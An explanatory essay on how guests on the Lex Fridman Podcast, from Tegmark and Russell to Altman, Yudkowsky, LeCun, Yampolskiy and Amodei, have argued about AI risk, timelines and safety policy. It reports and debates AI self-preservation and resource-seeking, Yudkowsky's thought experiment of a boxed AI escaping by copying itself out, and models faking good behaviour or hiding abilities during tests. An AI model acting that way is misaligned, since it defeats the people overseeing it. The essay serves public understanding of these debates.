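# The Lex Fridman Podcast as a venue for AI leaders' views on risk

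## The host, the format and the early guests, 2018 to 2022

The Lex Fridman Podcast is a long-form interview show that began with artificial intelligence and now also covers politics, history, physics and martial arts. Its host, Lex Fridman, is a computer scientist with a research post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He launched it in 2018 as the Artificial Intelligence Podcast and renamed it after himself in 2020. He has interviewed the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia at length, as well as people who expect the technology those companies are building to kill everyone.

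Fridman was about eleven when his family left the former Soviet Union for the Chicago suburbs. According to *The Idiot* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review profile for which he declined an interview, he earned a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Drexel University in 2014, with a dissertation on recognising people by how they use a computer or phone. He joined MIT the next year as a postdoctoral associate and later became a research scientist. He had already tried one interview show, *Take It Uneasy*, whose guests were mostly from judo.

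The new podcast grew out of teaching. Fridman recorded the first conversation, with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, for an MIT course and introduced it as a video, which may be why sources differ on when the podcast began. The magazine gives April 2018, while the audio feed dates the episode, *Max Tegmark* (2018), to 26 August. Most of the early guests worked on AI. *Lexicap*, a collection of machine-made transcripts by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, lists Yoshua Bengio at number 4, Stuart Russell at 9 and OpenAI's Greg Brockman at 17. AI appears less often later in the list. Episodes 196 to 205 cover North Korea, drug smuggling, string theory and ultramarathons, and none has AI in its title.

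### The Autopilot study and the Musk interview

Fridman's break came from a paper about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching and take over when it errs. Earlier research suggested that people supervise such systems badly because they grow complacent. In April 2019, Fridman and colleagues reported in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* that the drivers they had filmed did not grow complacent. Autopilot had driven 34.8% of the miles in their data. They reviewed 18,928 moments when it disengaged, identified roughly 8,700 "tricky situations", and judged whether the driver had responded in time. According to the breakdown relayed in Slashdot's *MIT Study*, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of those situations and reacted quickly in another 4.5%. The researchers recorded no slow or missed responses, and called this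 behavior "functional vigilance".

Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor who advised the US road-safety regulator, called the study "deeply flawed" and objected to its method and small sample. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, suggested that Fridman should have sought peer review before press coverage. He blocked her on Twitter, as Edward Niedermeyer reported in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. Niedermeyer disclosed that Fridman had blocked him too, but his critique rests on checkable details. MIT had screened its short-term drivers for criminal and driving records and trained them more thoroughly than a dealer trains a buyer. The long-term drivers were Tesla owners who had volunteered, some through fan forums, and who knew they were being filmed. The data contained no crashes. Niedermeyer also credited the researchers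 with raising a serious caveat themselves, that drivers may have stayed alert because Autopilot was still unreliable, in which case a better system would make them worse supervisors.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quoted the abstract of Fridman's study on Twitter without the caveats, and Tesla offered Fridman an interview. Fridman opened episode 18, *Elon Musk*, by saying that Tesla had approached him, that he had full control of the questions and the edit, and that he had never owned Tesla stock or taken the company's money for research. He then raised one criticism of the study with Musk, that a careless minority might behave differently from the volunteers. Musk replied that the issue would soon be moot, because the car would drive so well that a human who intervened would make it less safe. "I'd be shocked if it's not next year", he said. Fridman disagreed with him about cameras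 that monitor the driver, which Musk thought would be pointless once the system was much better than a person.

In 2021, MIT researchers using data from the project that Fridman used to lead found that drivers paid noticeably less attention to the road with Autopilot on, as Electrek, an electric-car news site, reported. Loveday (2021), in *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study*, thought the result compelling but obvious. It undermined Musk's reassuring interpretation of the 2019 paper, though it does not strictly refute the paper itself, since a driver can look away more often and still take over in time. By then the 2019 paper was no longer on MIT's website, and Fridman had moved from the group where he did the work to an unpaid post in another MIT department. Since 2022 he has been a research scientist at MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems.

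The Columbia Journalism Review credits the Musk interview with raising the podcast's audience from thousands to millions and giving Fridman access to Silicon Valley. He already had some access, since Brockman and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt had appeared before Musk, but the later run of technology executives seems unlikely without the Musk interview.

### Format and audience

Episodes commonly last two or three hours, and some run much longer, though the first took 83 minutes. Fridman rarely interrupts, and he asks very different guests the same questions about love, death, advice for young people and, above all, the meaning of life. People disagree about whether this approach draws guests out or lets them avoid scrutiny.

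The early episodes open with Fridman's introduction. Recent ones open with an excerpt from the conversation, labeled "Episode highlight" in the podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, so listeners can hear a striking line before the question that prompted it. Sponsors pay for the show. In 2020 the presenting sponsor was a payments app, and Fridman read a discount code at the end. By 2025 he was opening with long personal monologues about products such as Shopify and Athletic Greens.

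The podcast's website now publishes transcripts made by people, with timestamps that link to the video and a warning that they may contain errors. For the early years, the most convenient text is Karpathy's, but it comes from speech-recognition software and needs some care. The Musk captions, for example, have "mood point" instead of "moot point".

In December 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review reported that the YouTube channel had close to five million subscribers, up from 3.6 million in February 2024, and close to a billion total views. A more exact but undated count gives 4.88 million subscribers and 855 million views. These totals are for the whole channel, which includes interviews with wrestlers and prime ministers as well as AI researchers, and the view counts do not show how many people watched a full three-hour interview.

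### The vocabulary

Six terms recur on the show. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, though guests define it differently, which affects the dates they predict for it. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. *Alignment* is getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. An *existential risk* is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. *P(doom)* is a person's informal estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, which nobody has a method for calculating.

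### What the early guests said about risk

Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology. In the podcast's first episode, he described AGI as "a machine that can do everything as well as we can". He thought a lower threshold was more important, the point at which machines do AI research better than people. After that, he argued, the pace of progress would depend on machines rather than on human development cycles that take years.

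Tegmark argued that such a machine would be dangerous even without malice. He defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and said that a capable machine given almost any goal will acquire others, because it cannot finish the job if someone destroys it and can usually do the job better with more resources. His example was a robot sent out to buy food and cook an Italian dinner. If someone attacks it on the street, it has a reason to defend itself even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't cook the dinner if it is broken. Tegmark compared the position of people facing a smarter machine with different goals to that of a rhinoceros species that humans had recently driven extinct. Humans didn't hate the rhinos, but they were more intelligent and their interests conflicted with the rhinos'.

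Stuart Russell reached the same conclusion from engineering. He is a professor at Berkeley and co-wrote the textbook from which Fridman had learned AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Featured in MIT Interview* (2018) dates their conversation to that December. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell*, he traced the trouble to his field's standard method of building a machine that optimises and then giving it an objective. He compared this to King Midas asking for everything he touched to turn to gold. People cannot write down in advance everything they care about, he argued, so the objective will be wrong somewhere, and a machine that treats it as certain has no reason to change course when they object.

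Russell proposed leaving the machine unsure of what it is supposed to maximise. If a person then says "don't do that", the objection is evidence about what the person wants, and the machine defers because it is trying to find that out. But many of the field's standard methods assume a known objective and stop working without one, and the human becomes a second player in the mathematical problem, whose choices carry information. Russell offered this as a research direction and admitted that it did not address two dangers. Somebody malicious could build an unsafe system, and people could hand over so much of the running of civilisation that they forget how to do it.

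Tegmark wanted engineers to start with a more modest remedy, "kindergarten ethics", meaning the rules nearly everyone accepts. The Germanwings pilot who killed everyone on board in 2015 had told the autopilot to descend into the Alps, and it carried out the command even though it had the maps. Tegmark thought aircraft computers should reject such commands. He left open the much harder question of whose values an AGI should adopt, but said a few people in a technology company should not settle it alone.

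Both men were vague about dates and thought in decades. Tegmark said that perhaps half of AI researchers expected AGI within decades, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected it to take centuries. Russell put researchers' median estimate at 40 to 50 years, or roughly 2058 to 2068, but guessed that it would take longer because about half a dozen major breakthroughs were still needed. He did not find that reassuring, and gave the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in a speech in September 1933. By Russell's account, Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

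Russell told that story to explain why so many of his colleagues dismissed the danger. He said physicists had not wanted a super-weapon to be possible, and AI researchers did not want their life's work to threaten humanity. He collected their excuses, such as that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Tegmark had a different explanation for people at companies. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that they always said on panels there was nothing to worry about, though many were as concerned in private as anyone. For a chief executive, he said, the danger was "not something you want to go on record saying", because journalists would print a picture of the Terminator next to it. Both explanations are guesses about other people's motives, and Tegmark's depends on private conversations that a listener cannot check. But his also implies that chief executives would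 play down the danger in public, which can be checked against their later interviews on the podcast.

Risk was still marginal in these conversations. Fridman's first question to Tegmark was about intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, and the remark about AGI within decades came in reply to a question about whether people could fall in love with a machine. With Russell, he spent more than half an hour on chess, Go and the history of the field before raising the loss of control. Of these guests, Russell tied the subject most firmly to the present. He argued that social-media algorithms had learned to make people more extreme because extreme people click more predictably, and that nobody had been required to show the software was safe before it reached billions of users. Fridman countered that customers can leave a product that harms society. Russell answered that by then the product might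 have broken the political system the market depends on.

Nick Bostrom appeared on the podcast in March 2020. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had done much to make the subject respectable. He and Fridman spent the first hour and 40 minutes discussing whether the universe is a computer simulation. Fridman then suggested they talk about superintelligence, "at least for a little bit". Bostrom defined it as much greater general cognitive capacity than humans have, and said that a system able only to type text on a screen could still have very strong effects on the world. He thought it fairly likely that progress would become extremely rapid at some point around the level of human ability, and very unlikely that it would stop at that level.

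Fridman asked how a purely digital system could threaten human existence, but Bostrom chose to stress the benefits of AI instead. He said he had written the book when hardly anyone was considering what would happen if AI succeeded. Research groups were now working on alignment, and he felt that the upside had become neglected. When Fridman suggested that building something smarter than ourselves means losing control, Bostrom said that this did not follow, since people were working to keep such systems in the service of human values. Fridman replied that he had misspoken and had meant that humans would lose their specialness. They then discussed utopia and the meaning of life. After the interview, Fridman read a passage from Bostrom's writing that contained the bluntest sentence about risk in the episode: "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial and error."

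## The argument over whether AI will kill everyone, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time, on 14 March 2023. Within just over two weeks, Fridman had published two long interviews about it with people who drew opposite conclusions. The episode *Sam Altman* (2023) came out on 25 March, and *Eliezer Yudkowsky* followed within days. Altman runs OpenAI, and Yudkowsky is a self-taught researcher and writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit. Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone.

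### Altman's case for early release

In 2023, Fridman asked Altman to make the best case for Yudkowsky's view that AI will kill everyone. Altman replied that there was "some chance of that" and that people had to acknowledge it or they would not put enough effort into preventing it. For the full case, he referred listeners to a blog post by Yudkowsky on why alignment is hard, which he thought was well reasoned, though he disagreed with a lot of it. Tegmark had said in 2018 that chief executives would not admit to such fears on the record, but Altman did, without saying how large he thought the chance was.

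Altman said nobody had yet found a way to align a very powerful system. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two of the model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. He said this worked at the current scale, and that it might do more to make the model useful than safe.

Altman disagreed with Yudkowsky about method. Because so many early predictions about AI had turned out wrong, he thought the only way forward was to try things, learn early and limit the number of situations in which people must succeed the first time. He thought much of the founding work on AI safety predated the success of deep learning and had not been updated to reflect it. He argued that releasing flawed systems lets outsiders find faults that OpenAI would have missed and gives institutions time to adapt while mistakes still do little harm.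 OpenAI still spent months testing and adjusting GPT-4, which it had finished the previous summer, before releasing it.

Altman then asked Fridman to picture a grid. AGI might begin to arrive soon or in 20 years, and the "takeoff", the progress from AGI to something much more powerful, might be fast or slow. He asked which combination was safest. Fridman said sooner felt safer, and Altman agreed. Altman considered a slow takeoff that starts soon the most likely good outcome, said OpenAI made its decisions with that in mind, and said he was "very afraid of the fast takeoffs". He thought a slow takeoff would be harder to get if AGI came later but did not explain why. The usual reasoning is that chips and data centers keep accumulating in the meantime, so whoever finds the missing idea can scale it up at once.

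This conclusion is convenient for a company that wants to build AGI soon, though that doesn't make it wrong. A more awkward problem is that Altman wanted alignment to improve faster than capability, but also said the two are hard to separate because a technique that improves one generally improves the other. If so, it is difficult to see how OpenAI would know which was ahead.

He did not define AGI, but he was sure that GPT-4 did not qualify and said that a science-fiction novel with GPT-4 as its AGI would be a bad book. He would not call a system a superintelligence unless it could add significantly to scientific knowledge, and he suspected that language models needed at least one more big idea to reach that point. His immediate worries were disinformation and economic shocks, neither of which requires a superintelligence.

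### One critical try

Altman wanted to limit the number of situations in which people have to get it right the first time, but Yudkowsky's argument would still apply if there were only one.

Yudkowsky began from the fact that nobody designs a model like GPT-4 in detail. Training sets an enormous array of numbers, and people can read every number without knowing what the system is doing. According to TwinMind's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a machine-made summary of the episode, he guessed that if half of today's physicists took up the problem, they might understand such models in 30 or 40 years.

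Scientists normally overcome ignorance on this scale by trying and failing repeatedly. The researchers who founded the field of AI in 1956 were far too optimistic, but their successors had decades to discover that. Yudkowsky argued that if everyone's survival had depended on the founders being right the first time, everyone would be dead. In his view, superintelligence creates that situation. The first critical try is the first system strong enough to kill everyone, and if its goals are wrong, nobody will survive to correct them. He thinks people could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries.

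Yann LeCun argued that nobody will suddenly discover the secret of AGI and switch it on. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made his third appearance on the show in March 2024. He said engineers would first build something about as clever as a cat, then improve it and its safeguards together. He compared this to the development of the turbojet. Twin-engine jets can now carry people halfway round the world safely because engineers refined the engines over decades, without first producing a general theory of jet safety.

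LeCun also thought language models were the wrong way to reach human-level AI, because text contains too little information about the world. A large model at that time trained on about 10^13 tokens, or word fragments, of roughly two bytes each, for a total of 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry around 20 megabytes a second. The child has therefore received about 10^15 bytes, about 50 times as much as the model. The comparison is rough, since bytes measure how much data arrives and not how much a learner can use. Language-model systems have since become better at reasoning than his account of their limits suggested.

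Other guests shared his optimism but gave weaker reasons for it. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told Fridman in December 2023 that tools this powerful were more likely to save humanity than to destroy it.

If LeCun is right that progress will be gradual, people will have many more chances to learn before anything dangerous exists. There will still be a first dangerous system, and the lessons from earlier systems will help only if they apply to it.

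### Checking the work of a smarter system

Yudkowsky objected to the idea of having AI do the alignment research, because you can train a system only on what you can check. A chess program improves because it is easy to tell who won the game. With a proposal for aligning a superintelligence, he said, the only test is whether it convinces the people reading it, so training rewards whatever convinces them, and a more capable system gets better at finding the flaws in its judges. He cited his own years of argument with Paul Christiano, a much more optimistic alignment researcher. Intelligent onlookers still could not tell which of them was right, even though both were human and neither was trying to deceive anybody.

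Tegmark gave the best answer to this on the show when he returned that April. He pointed out that finding a mathematical proof can be extremely hard, while checking one is mechanical. People could therefore demand that an AI supply a proof that its software meets their requirements, and run the proof through a checker simple enough for them to understand. The checker would block any software that came without a proof of safety, whereas a virus scanner blocks programs it recognises as harmful.

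That removes the need to trust the machine's arguments, at least for properties that somebody can state exactly. The hard part is then writing the requirement. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*) that he had seen no progress on turning words such as "good" and "desirable" into something a programmer could use. Russell had described the same problem with the story of King Midas, and a proof that the machine meets its specification would not solve it.

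Yudkowsky made his own exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, where researchers can often tell whether they have found something real. He wanted funders to put a lot of money into the field, but said it was moving far too slowly to keep up with the models.

### What weak systems can teach

Altman's plan depends on people learning from early systems how to handle later ones. Yudkowsky thought those lessons would stop applying when they mattered most. A weak system's makers can learn something from its good behavior because it cannot fool them. But a strong system can work out that its makers want to see good behavior, and they would then see it whether or not the system was aligned. A model could cross the threshold between the two without anyone noticing.

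Fridman pressed this point hardest with Yampolskiy in June 2024, arguing that a model that helps people write emails does not turn in a single step into one that destroys civilisation. He said engineers who know GPT-4 will have a fair idea of what GPT-5 can do and can prepare defenses. Yampolskiy replied that developers find out what a model can do only after training it, and keep discovering more for years. He said tests can catch a system lying but cannot establish that it never will. He compared a model's hidden abilities to a savant's ability to multiply 20-digit numbers in his head, which nobody would discover without thinking to ask.

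Altman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that OpenAI could use much smaller training runs to predict how a fully trained model would perform, and that this was close to a science. That is some evidence against the view that developers have no idea what is coming. But a forecast of general performance doesn't show which abilities a model will have, or whether it will behave differently when nobody is testing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what tests show a model can do, so it depends on those tests being good enough.

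### A fast mind held by slow captors

Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to argue that people could not simply keep a misaligned system locked up, and he spent a good part of the interview trying to get Fridman to work through it. In the scenario, a human mind runs at computer speed inside a box built by aliens who think far more slowly and less well. The box is connected to the aliens' internet, and the human objects to something about the way they run their world. The human could try to talk one of them into opening the box, but each reply would seem to take an age. It would be quicker to find a hole in the aliens' security and escape by copying the mind out of the box. By the time the aliens noticed, the human would have had the equivalent of years to prepare.

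He meant this to make listeners imagine losing a conflict with something that moves faster than they do and sees options they don't, instead of the common picture of superintelligence as a very clever professor who knows a lot of facts. To illustrate those options, he also said that if you sent the plans for an air conditioner back a thousand years, people might manage to build it and still not understand why cold air came out.

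The thought experiment assumes that the AI wants to escape, and shows that a box is a poor defense if it does. Yudkowsky argued for that assumption separately. He made the same point about resources as Tegmark had in 2018, and added that most goals, pursued as far as possible, leave no room for people. LeCun called it a fallacy to suppose that an intelligent system will want to take over. He said the drive to dominate belongs to social species such as chimpanzees, and that orangutans, which are nearly as clever but live mostly alone, don't have it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further on the show in June 2023, arguing that attributing any motives to software is a category error.

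LeCun's reply counters the idea that intelligence brings ambition, but Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on ambition, and neither did Tegmark's story of the cooking robot. LeCun's better answer was to design systems that choose actions by planning towards an objective, under constraints that engineers build in and the system cannot override. He accepted that nobody would get the constraints right at the first attempt and expected to correct them along the way, so the dispute is again about whether there will be time to correct them.

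Fridman raised a different objection, that these models learn from human writing and may take on something human from it. Yudkowsky did not accept that predicting people makes a system resemble them, since an actor can play a character without sharing the character's wishes. He also pointed to evolution, which selected humans only for passing on their genes but produced people who mostly do not care about that and who invented contraception. This is some evidence that a process can optimise hard for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. But it is a single case, and evolution did not work from millions of books describing the kind of mind it would produce. A model that has absorbed human values along with human grammar might well be less alien than the prisoner in the box.

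### Open models and dates

The guests' views on open-sourcing (publishing a model so that anyone can run and alter it) follow from these arguments. Yudkowsky strongly opposed open-sourcing GPT-4. He thought OpenAI was right to keep even its design secret, and would have preferred the company to call itself "Closed AI" and sell quietly to businesses. According to TwinMind, he responded to the claim that somebody else would publish such a model anyway by saying that this was no reason to do it first.

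On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman read Yampolskiy a post in which LeCun said that open research is the safest course and that people build AI and "have agency in what it becomes". Yampolskiy could not make a case for LeCun's side. He said developers no longer design these systems; they supply data and computing power, "water this plant", and then test the result. He granted that open-source software had an excellent record, but thought that record applied to tools and not to agents, which make their own decisions. Fridman sided with LeCun and argued for letting many people study the models while they are still weak, and regulating when the first serious sign of danger appears. Yampolskiy expected people to use a run of harmless releases as an excuse for the next one.

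LeCun also had a political reason, which Yampolskiy did not address in his answer. LeCun told Fridman that if people come to get most of their information through AI assistants, a few companies on the American west coast should not control all of those assistants. He wanted a variety of assistants for the same reason people want a variety of newspapers.

Yudkowsky was less certain about timelines than his reputation suggests. He said that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected this kind of model ever to become, and that he was trying not to make the same mistake again. He thought it might be on the threshold of general intelligence, and that GPT-5 might be unmistakably past it. He had expected a further discovery to make the arrival of general intelligence obvious, but the progress he saw looked more gradual. This counts in favor of Altman and LeCun, though only on the speed of progress.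 He still advised young listeners not to count on a long life.

### The call for a pause

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter in the same month as the Altman and Yudkowsky interviews. It asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, Russell and Bengio signed it. Tegmark argued for the pause on Fridman's podcast in April.

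Tegmark thought many AI company leaders wanted to slow down but could not, because any company that stopped alone would lose its place to the others. He called this trap Moloch, a name that people worried about AI often use for races that harm everyone in them. Altman had used the name too, though the transcript on the Lex Fridman Podcast page records it as a "mollusk problem". Tegmark thought public pressure on all the companies at once would allow each of them to stop. He called the competition a suicide race rather than an arms race, because if people lose control of the machine, it makes no difference who built it.

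He wanted to use the six months to agree on safety requirements and let governments catch up. AI had advanced faster than he expected, and policy more slowly. Companies had already taught powerful systems to write code, connected them to the internet and shown them how to influence people, all of which researchers worried about safety had once hoped to avoid. He cited human cloning as a counterexample to the claim that no one ever gives up a profitable technology.

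No major laboratory paused. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from 2024, Altman predicted "a giant power struggle" on the way to AGI. Yudkowsky had declined to sign the letter because it asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down the large computing clusters indefinitely and begin a crash program to make people more intelligent, reasoning that enhanced people would at least start out human.

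### Yampolskiy's near-certainty

Fridman introduced Yampolskiy by saying that the engineers he talks to put p(doom) between 1 and 20%, while Yampolskiy put it above 99.99%. When Fridman asked for the probability over the next hundred years, Yampolskiy replied that controlling a superintelligence forever would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he said is as impossible as perpetual motion. He said the software would have to be free of bugs on the first attempt and stay that way for a century or more, while it changed itself and malicious people tampered with it.

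The estimate depends heavily on the time span, because even a small yearly risk adds up if it never goes away. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is about 37%. To reach 99.99% within a hundred years, however, the risk has to be close to 9% every year, and nothing in the analogy supports a figure that high. Perpetual motion is impossible under the laws of physics, but no comparable law makes every bug in a superintelligence fatal. Fridman made nearly the same point when he said that there was a big leap from a system doing something unintended to a system killing billions.

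Yampolskiy distinguished three kinds of bad outcome. He used existential risk, or X-risk, to mean only extinction. In suffering risk, or S-risk, people are alive but wish they were dead. He imagined a malicious person using AI to torture others forever, once medicine had ended death from old age. Fridman doubted that many such people exist, arguing that most people who have done great evil believed they were doing good. Ikigai risk, or I-risk, is named after a Japanese word for what makes a life worth living. In this outcome, people are safe but have nothing to contribute because machines do every job better. Fridman suggested that people could carry on as chess players have, competing happily with one another although computers beat them all. Yampolskiy proposed a private virtual universe for each person, which would also remove the need to get eight billion people to agree on values.

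He defined AGI as a system that can do any work a person can, including physical labor. He thought existing models were already smarter than the average human when averaged over common tasks. He gave no date of his own for AGI, but noted that prediction markets at the time suggested 2026.

Fridman's other objections were practical. He had seen no AI system do serious damage, and he thought people would take a decade or two to trust one with power grids and governments. He also pointed out that people had panicked about new technology many times before, including cars. Yampolskiy answered that software already runs the power plants and the airlines, and that people adopt whatever seems to work. Earlier scares concerned tools, he said, while companies were now trying to build agents. Fridman suspected that the talk of agents was largely marketing. That suspicion now looks mistaken, because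 the companies have since put a great deal of money into agents that work for long stretches without supervision.

Yampolskiy's advice was that "The only way to win this game is not to play it." His theory about the lack of damage so far was that small accidents work like vaccines. If an accident kills twelve people and everyone else survives, the public concludes that AI is survivable. He may be right about how people react, but the theory makes his position very hard to test, because it would fit a record with many accidents as well as one with few.

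### Yudkowsky and LeCun since then

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build what he had described to Fridman. It works on "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions so that a system can use them to plan. The company raised about a billion dollars in March 2026. He still thinks that language models will not lead to human-level AI, and that people will be able to build obedience into whatever replaces them.

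Yudkowsky has not softened his position. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call for an international ban on building superintelligence. A month later, according to a summary of Modern Wisdom's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2025), he gave three ways a misaligned system would end humanity: as a side effect of what it was doing, by using people and their surroundings as raw material, or to remove a threat to itself. He remains more confident about the outcome than about how it would happen. On Sam Harris's Making Sense, he recommended predicting only what is easy to predict, and said that exactly how AI will go has "never been an easy call".

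## When AGI would come and what the labs would do, 2024 to 2026

Yudkowsky avoided giving dates for AGI, but Fridman asked five chief executives for them between March 2024 and March 2026. All five said the answer depends on what AGI means. Their definitions differed so much that one thought AGI had already arrived, while another gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

### Altman on who should control AGI

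Altman returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, four months after OpenAI's board had fired him and then taken him back within days. He said he used to love guessing when AGI would arrive, but had come to think the question was badly formed. He expected "quite capable systems" by the end of the decade, possibly somewhat sooner. He thought people today would find them remarkable but might be used to them by then, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

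He was more definite about what AGI would have to do. He said it should make the world economy feel different, which GPT-4 had not done, and that he would be most impressed by a system that significantly sped up scientific discovery. A year earlier, he had used nearly the same test for superintelligence.

Fridman asked Sam Altman whether he trusted himself with the power that would go to whoever built AGI first. Altman said that no one person should control OpenAI or AGI, and that he had never wanted extra voting power in the company. He also said governments should set the rules, because no company should be making these decisions. He admitted that his own history made his position harder to believe, because the board had the legal right to fire him but "in practice, it didn't quite work". He called that a governance failure. He wanted the board to answer to the whole world, as far as that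 was practical.

Losing control of the AI itself was not his top worry, though it had worried him more at times and might again. He called the idea of an AI escaping its box a "theatrical risk", one that would make a good film climax, and thought safety researchers' fixation on it had crowded out other serious dangers. He pointed out that air pollution has killed far more people than nuclear reactors, yet people are more afraid of living near a reactor. That comparison depends on a long record of deaths, so it is little help in judging a danger that, if Yudkowsky is right, would happen only once.

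### Amodei's extrapolation

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His November 2024 forecast, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, was the most detailed of the five. He dislikes the term AGI because he expects smooth progress rather than a single moment when AGI arrives. He compared this to the 1990s, when computers kept getting faster but there was never a day when people suddenly had supercomputers.

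Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI", and he defined it in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Fridman went through the definition on air. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can work alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for help only when it needs it. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

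Amodei based his case on scaling, or increasing a model's size, data and computing power together. He compared these to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops if one runs out. He guessed that scaling works because language contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones, though he called this pure speculation. A small network learns that a sentence needs a verb, a larger one learns to write sentences that make sense, and a still larger one manages paragraphs. He had first seen bigger models do better in 2014, while working on speech recognition, and had since watched one objection after another fail. He admitted he had "nothing but inductive inference" to show the trend would continue.

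He said models had been at the level of a high-school student two years earlier and an undergraduate one year earlier, and were now starting to reach PhD level. He added that anyone who eyeballed that rate would conclude that powerful AI would arrive "by 2026 or 2027".

He was not at all confident in the dates, called the method totally unscientific, and predicted that people would repeat the dates without his caveats, as the episode's opening clip largely did. He said that data might run out, companies might fail to build large enough computing clusters, or a disaster in Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips. He didn't fully believe the straight-line extrapolation and thought a mild delay was most likely, so his best guess was somewhat later than the dates people quote. He could still imagine AGI taking a hundred years, though he thought the plausible reasons for such a delay were disappearing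 quickly.

He had answers to two of the obstacles. On data, he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. On computing, he guessed that companies were then working at a scale of about $1 billion. He expected that to reach a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026, with ambitions for $100 billion clusters by 2027.

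### Why he expected five to ten years of change

Amodei distinguished the arrival of powerful AI from its effects, such as cures for most cancers. He expected the effects to take five or ten years, and argued against both people who expected them sooner and people who expected them later.

Amodei thought that people who expect AI to keep building better AI until every possible technology exists within days were neglecting physics. Faster chips take a long time to make, and in biology it is often quicker to run an experiment than to simulate one, however clever the simulator. He suggested that an AI vastly smarter than any economist might forecast the economy only a year ahead, while people struggle to forecast one quarter. Clinical trials and regulators would also slow progress. An AI could get around them only by ignoring human law, and he did not want a small group of developers deciding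 what was best for everyone.

Amodei attributed the opposite view to the economist Tyler Cowen: radical change will take 50 or 100 years, because organisations absorb technology slowly. Amodei had some sympathy with this, having sold AI to large companies and talked to governments. But he had repeatedly seen a few people inside these organisations push for AI because they understood what was coming, and get their way once they could point to a competitor already using it. He called his estimate an instinct and said he could easily see how it might be wrong. It was at least based on things he had seen happen, whereas the extrapolation to 2027 assumes that past trends will continue.

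### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Amodei's two biggest worries about the models themselves were misuse and autonomy. He thought the world had been fairly safe from mass murder because few people are both highly educated and eager to do something horrific, but he worried that a model could break that pattern by supplying the education. The autonomy risk is that a model given a lot of freedom to act does something its makers didn't want. In the clip that opens the episode, he also said he worried about people concentrating and abusing power, a prospect he called "very frightening".

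Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) deals with misuse and autonomy. Amodei's difficulty was that these dangers did not exist yet but were approaching fast. If a company heavily restricts harmless models, people stop believing its warnings, but if it waits for proof of danger, it may act too late. The RSP therefore uses if-then rules. Anthropic tests each new model, and if the model shows a certain dangerous ability, the company must apply matching safeguards. The thresholds need a margin so that the tests catch a model before it becomes dangerous. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Amodei described roughly as follows.

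| Level | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could lead to a catastrophe. His example was the chess computer Deep Blue. |
| ASL-2 | Provide some information about weapons, but not enough to be dangerous from start to finish. It can't replicate itself. He put the models of 2024 here. |
| ASL-3 | Make terrorists and other non-state groups significantly more capable of biological, nuclear or cyber attacks. |
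| ASL-4 | Help even a state that already has the expertise, or become the main source of the danger. It can also speed up AI research to some degree. |
| ASL-5 | Exceed humanity at any of these tasks. |

ASL-3 safeguards are mostly filters on what the model will discuss and security against theft. ASL-4 is harder because a model might be clever enough to hide its abilities during a test. Amodei said Anthropic would then need evidence other than the model's own answers, such as interpretability or the model's hidden reasoning. He wanted to keep the interpretability tools out of training because training a model against them would make them unreliable. The model's reasoning has since become weaker evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

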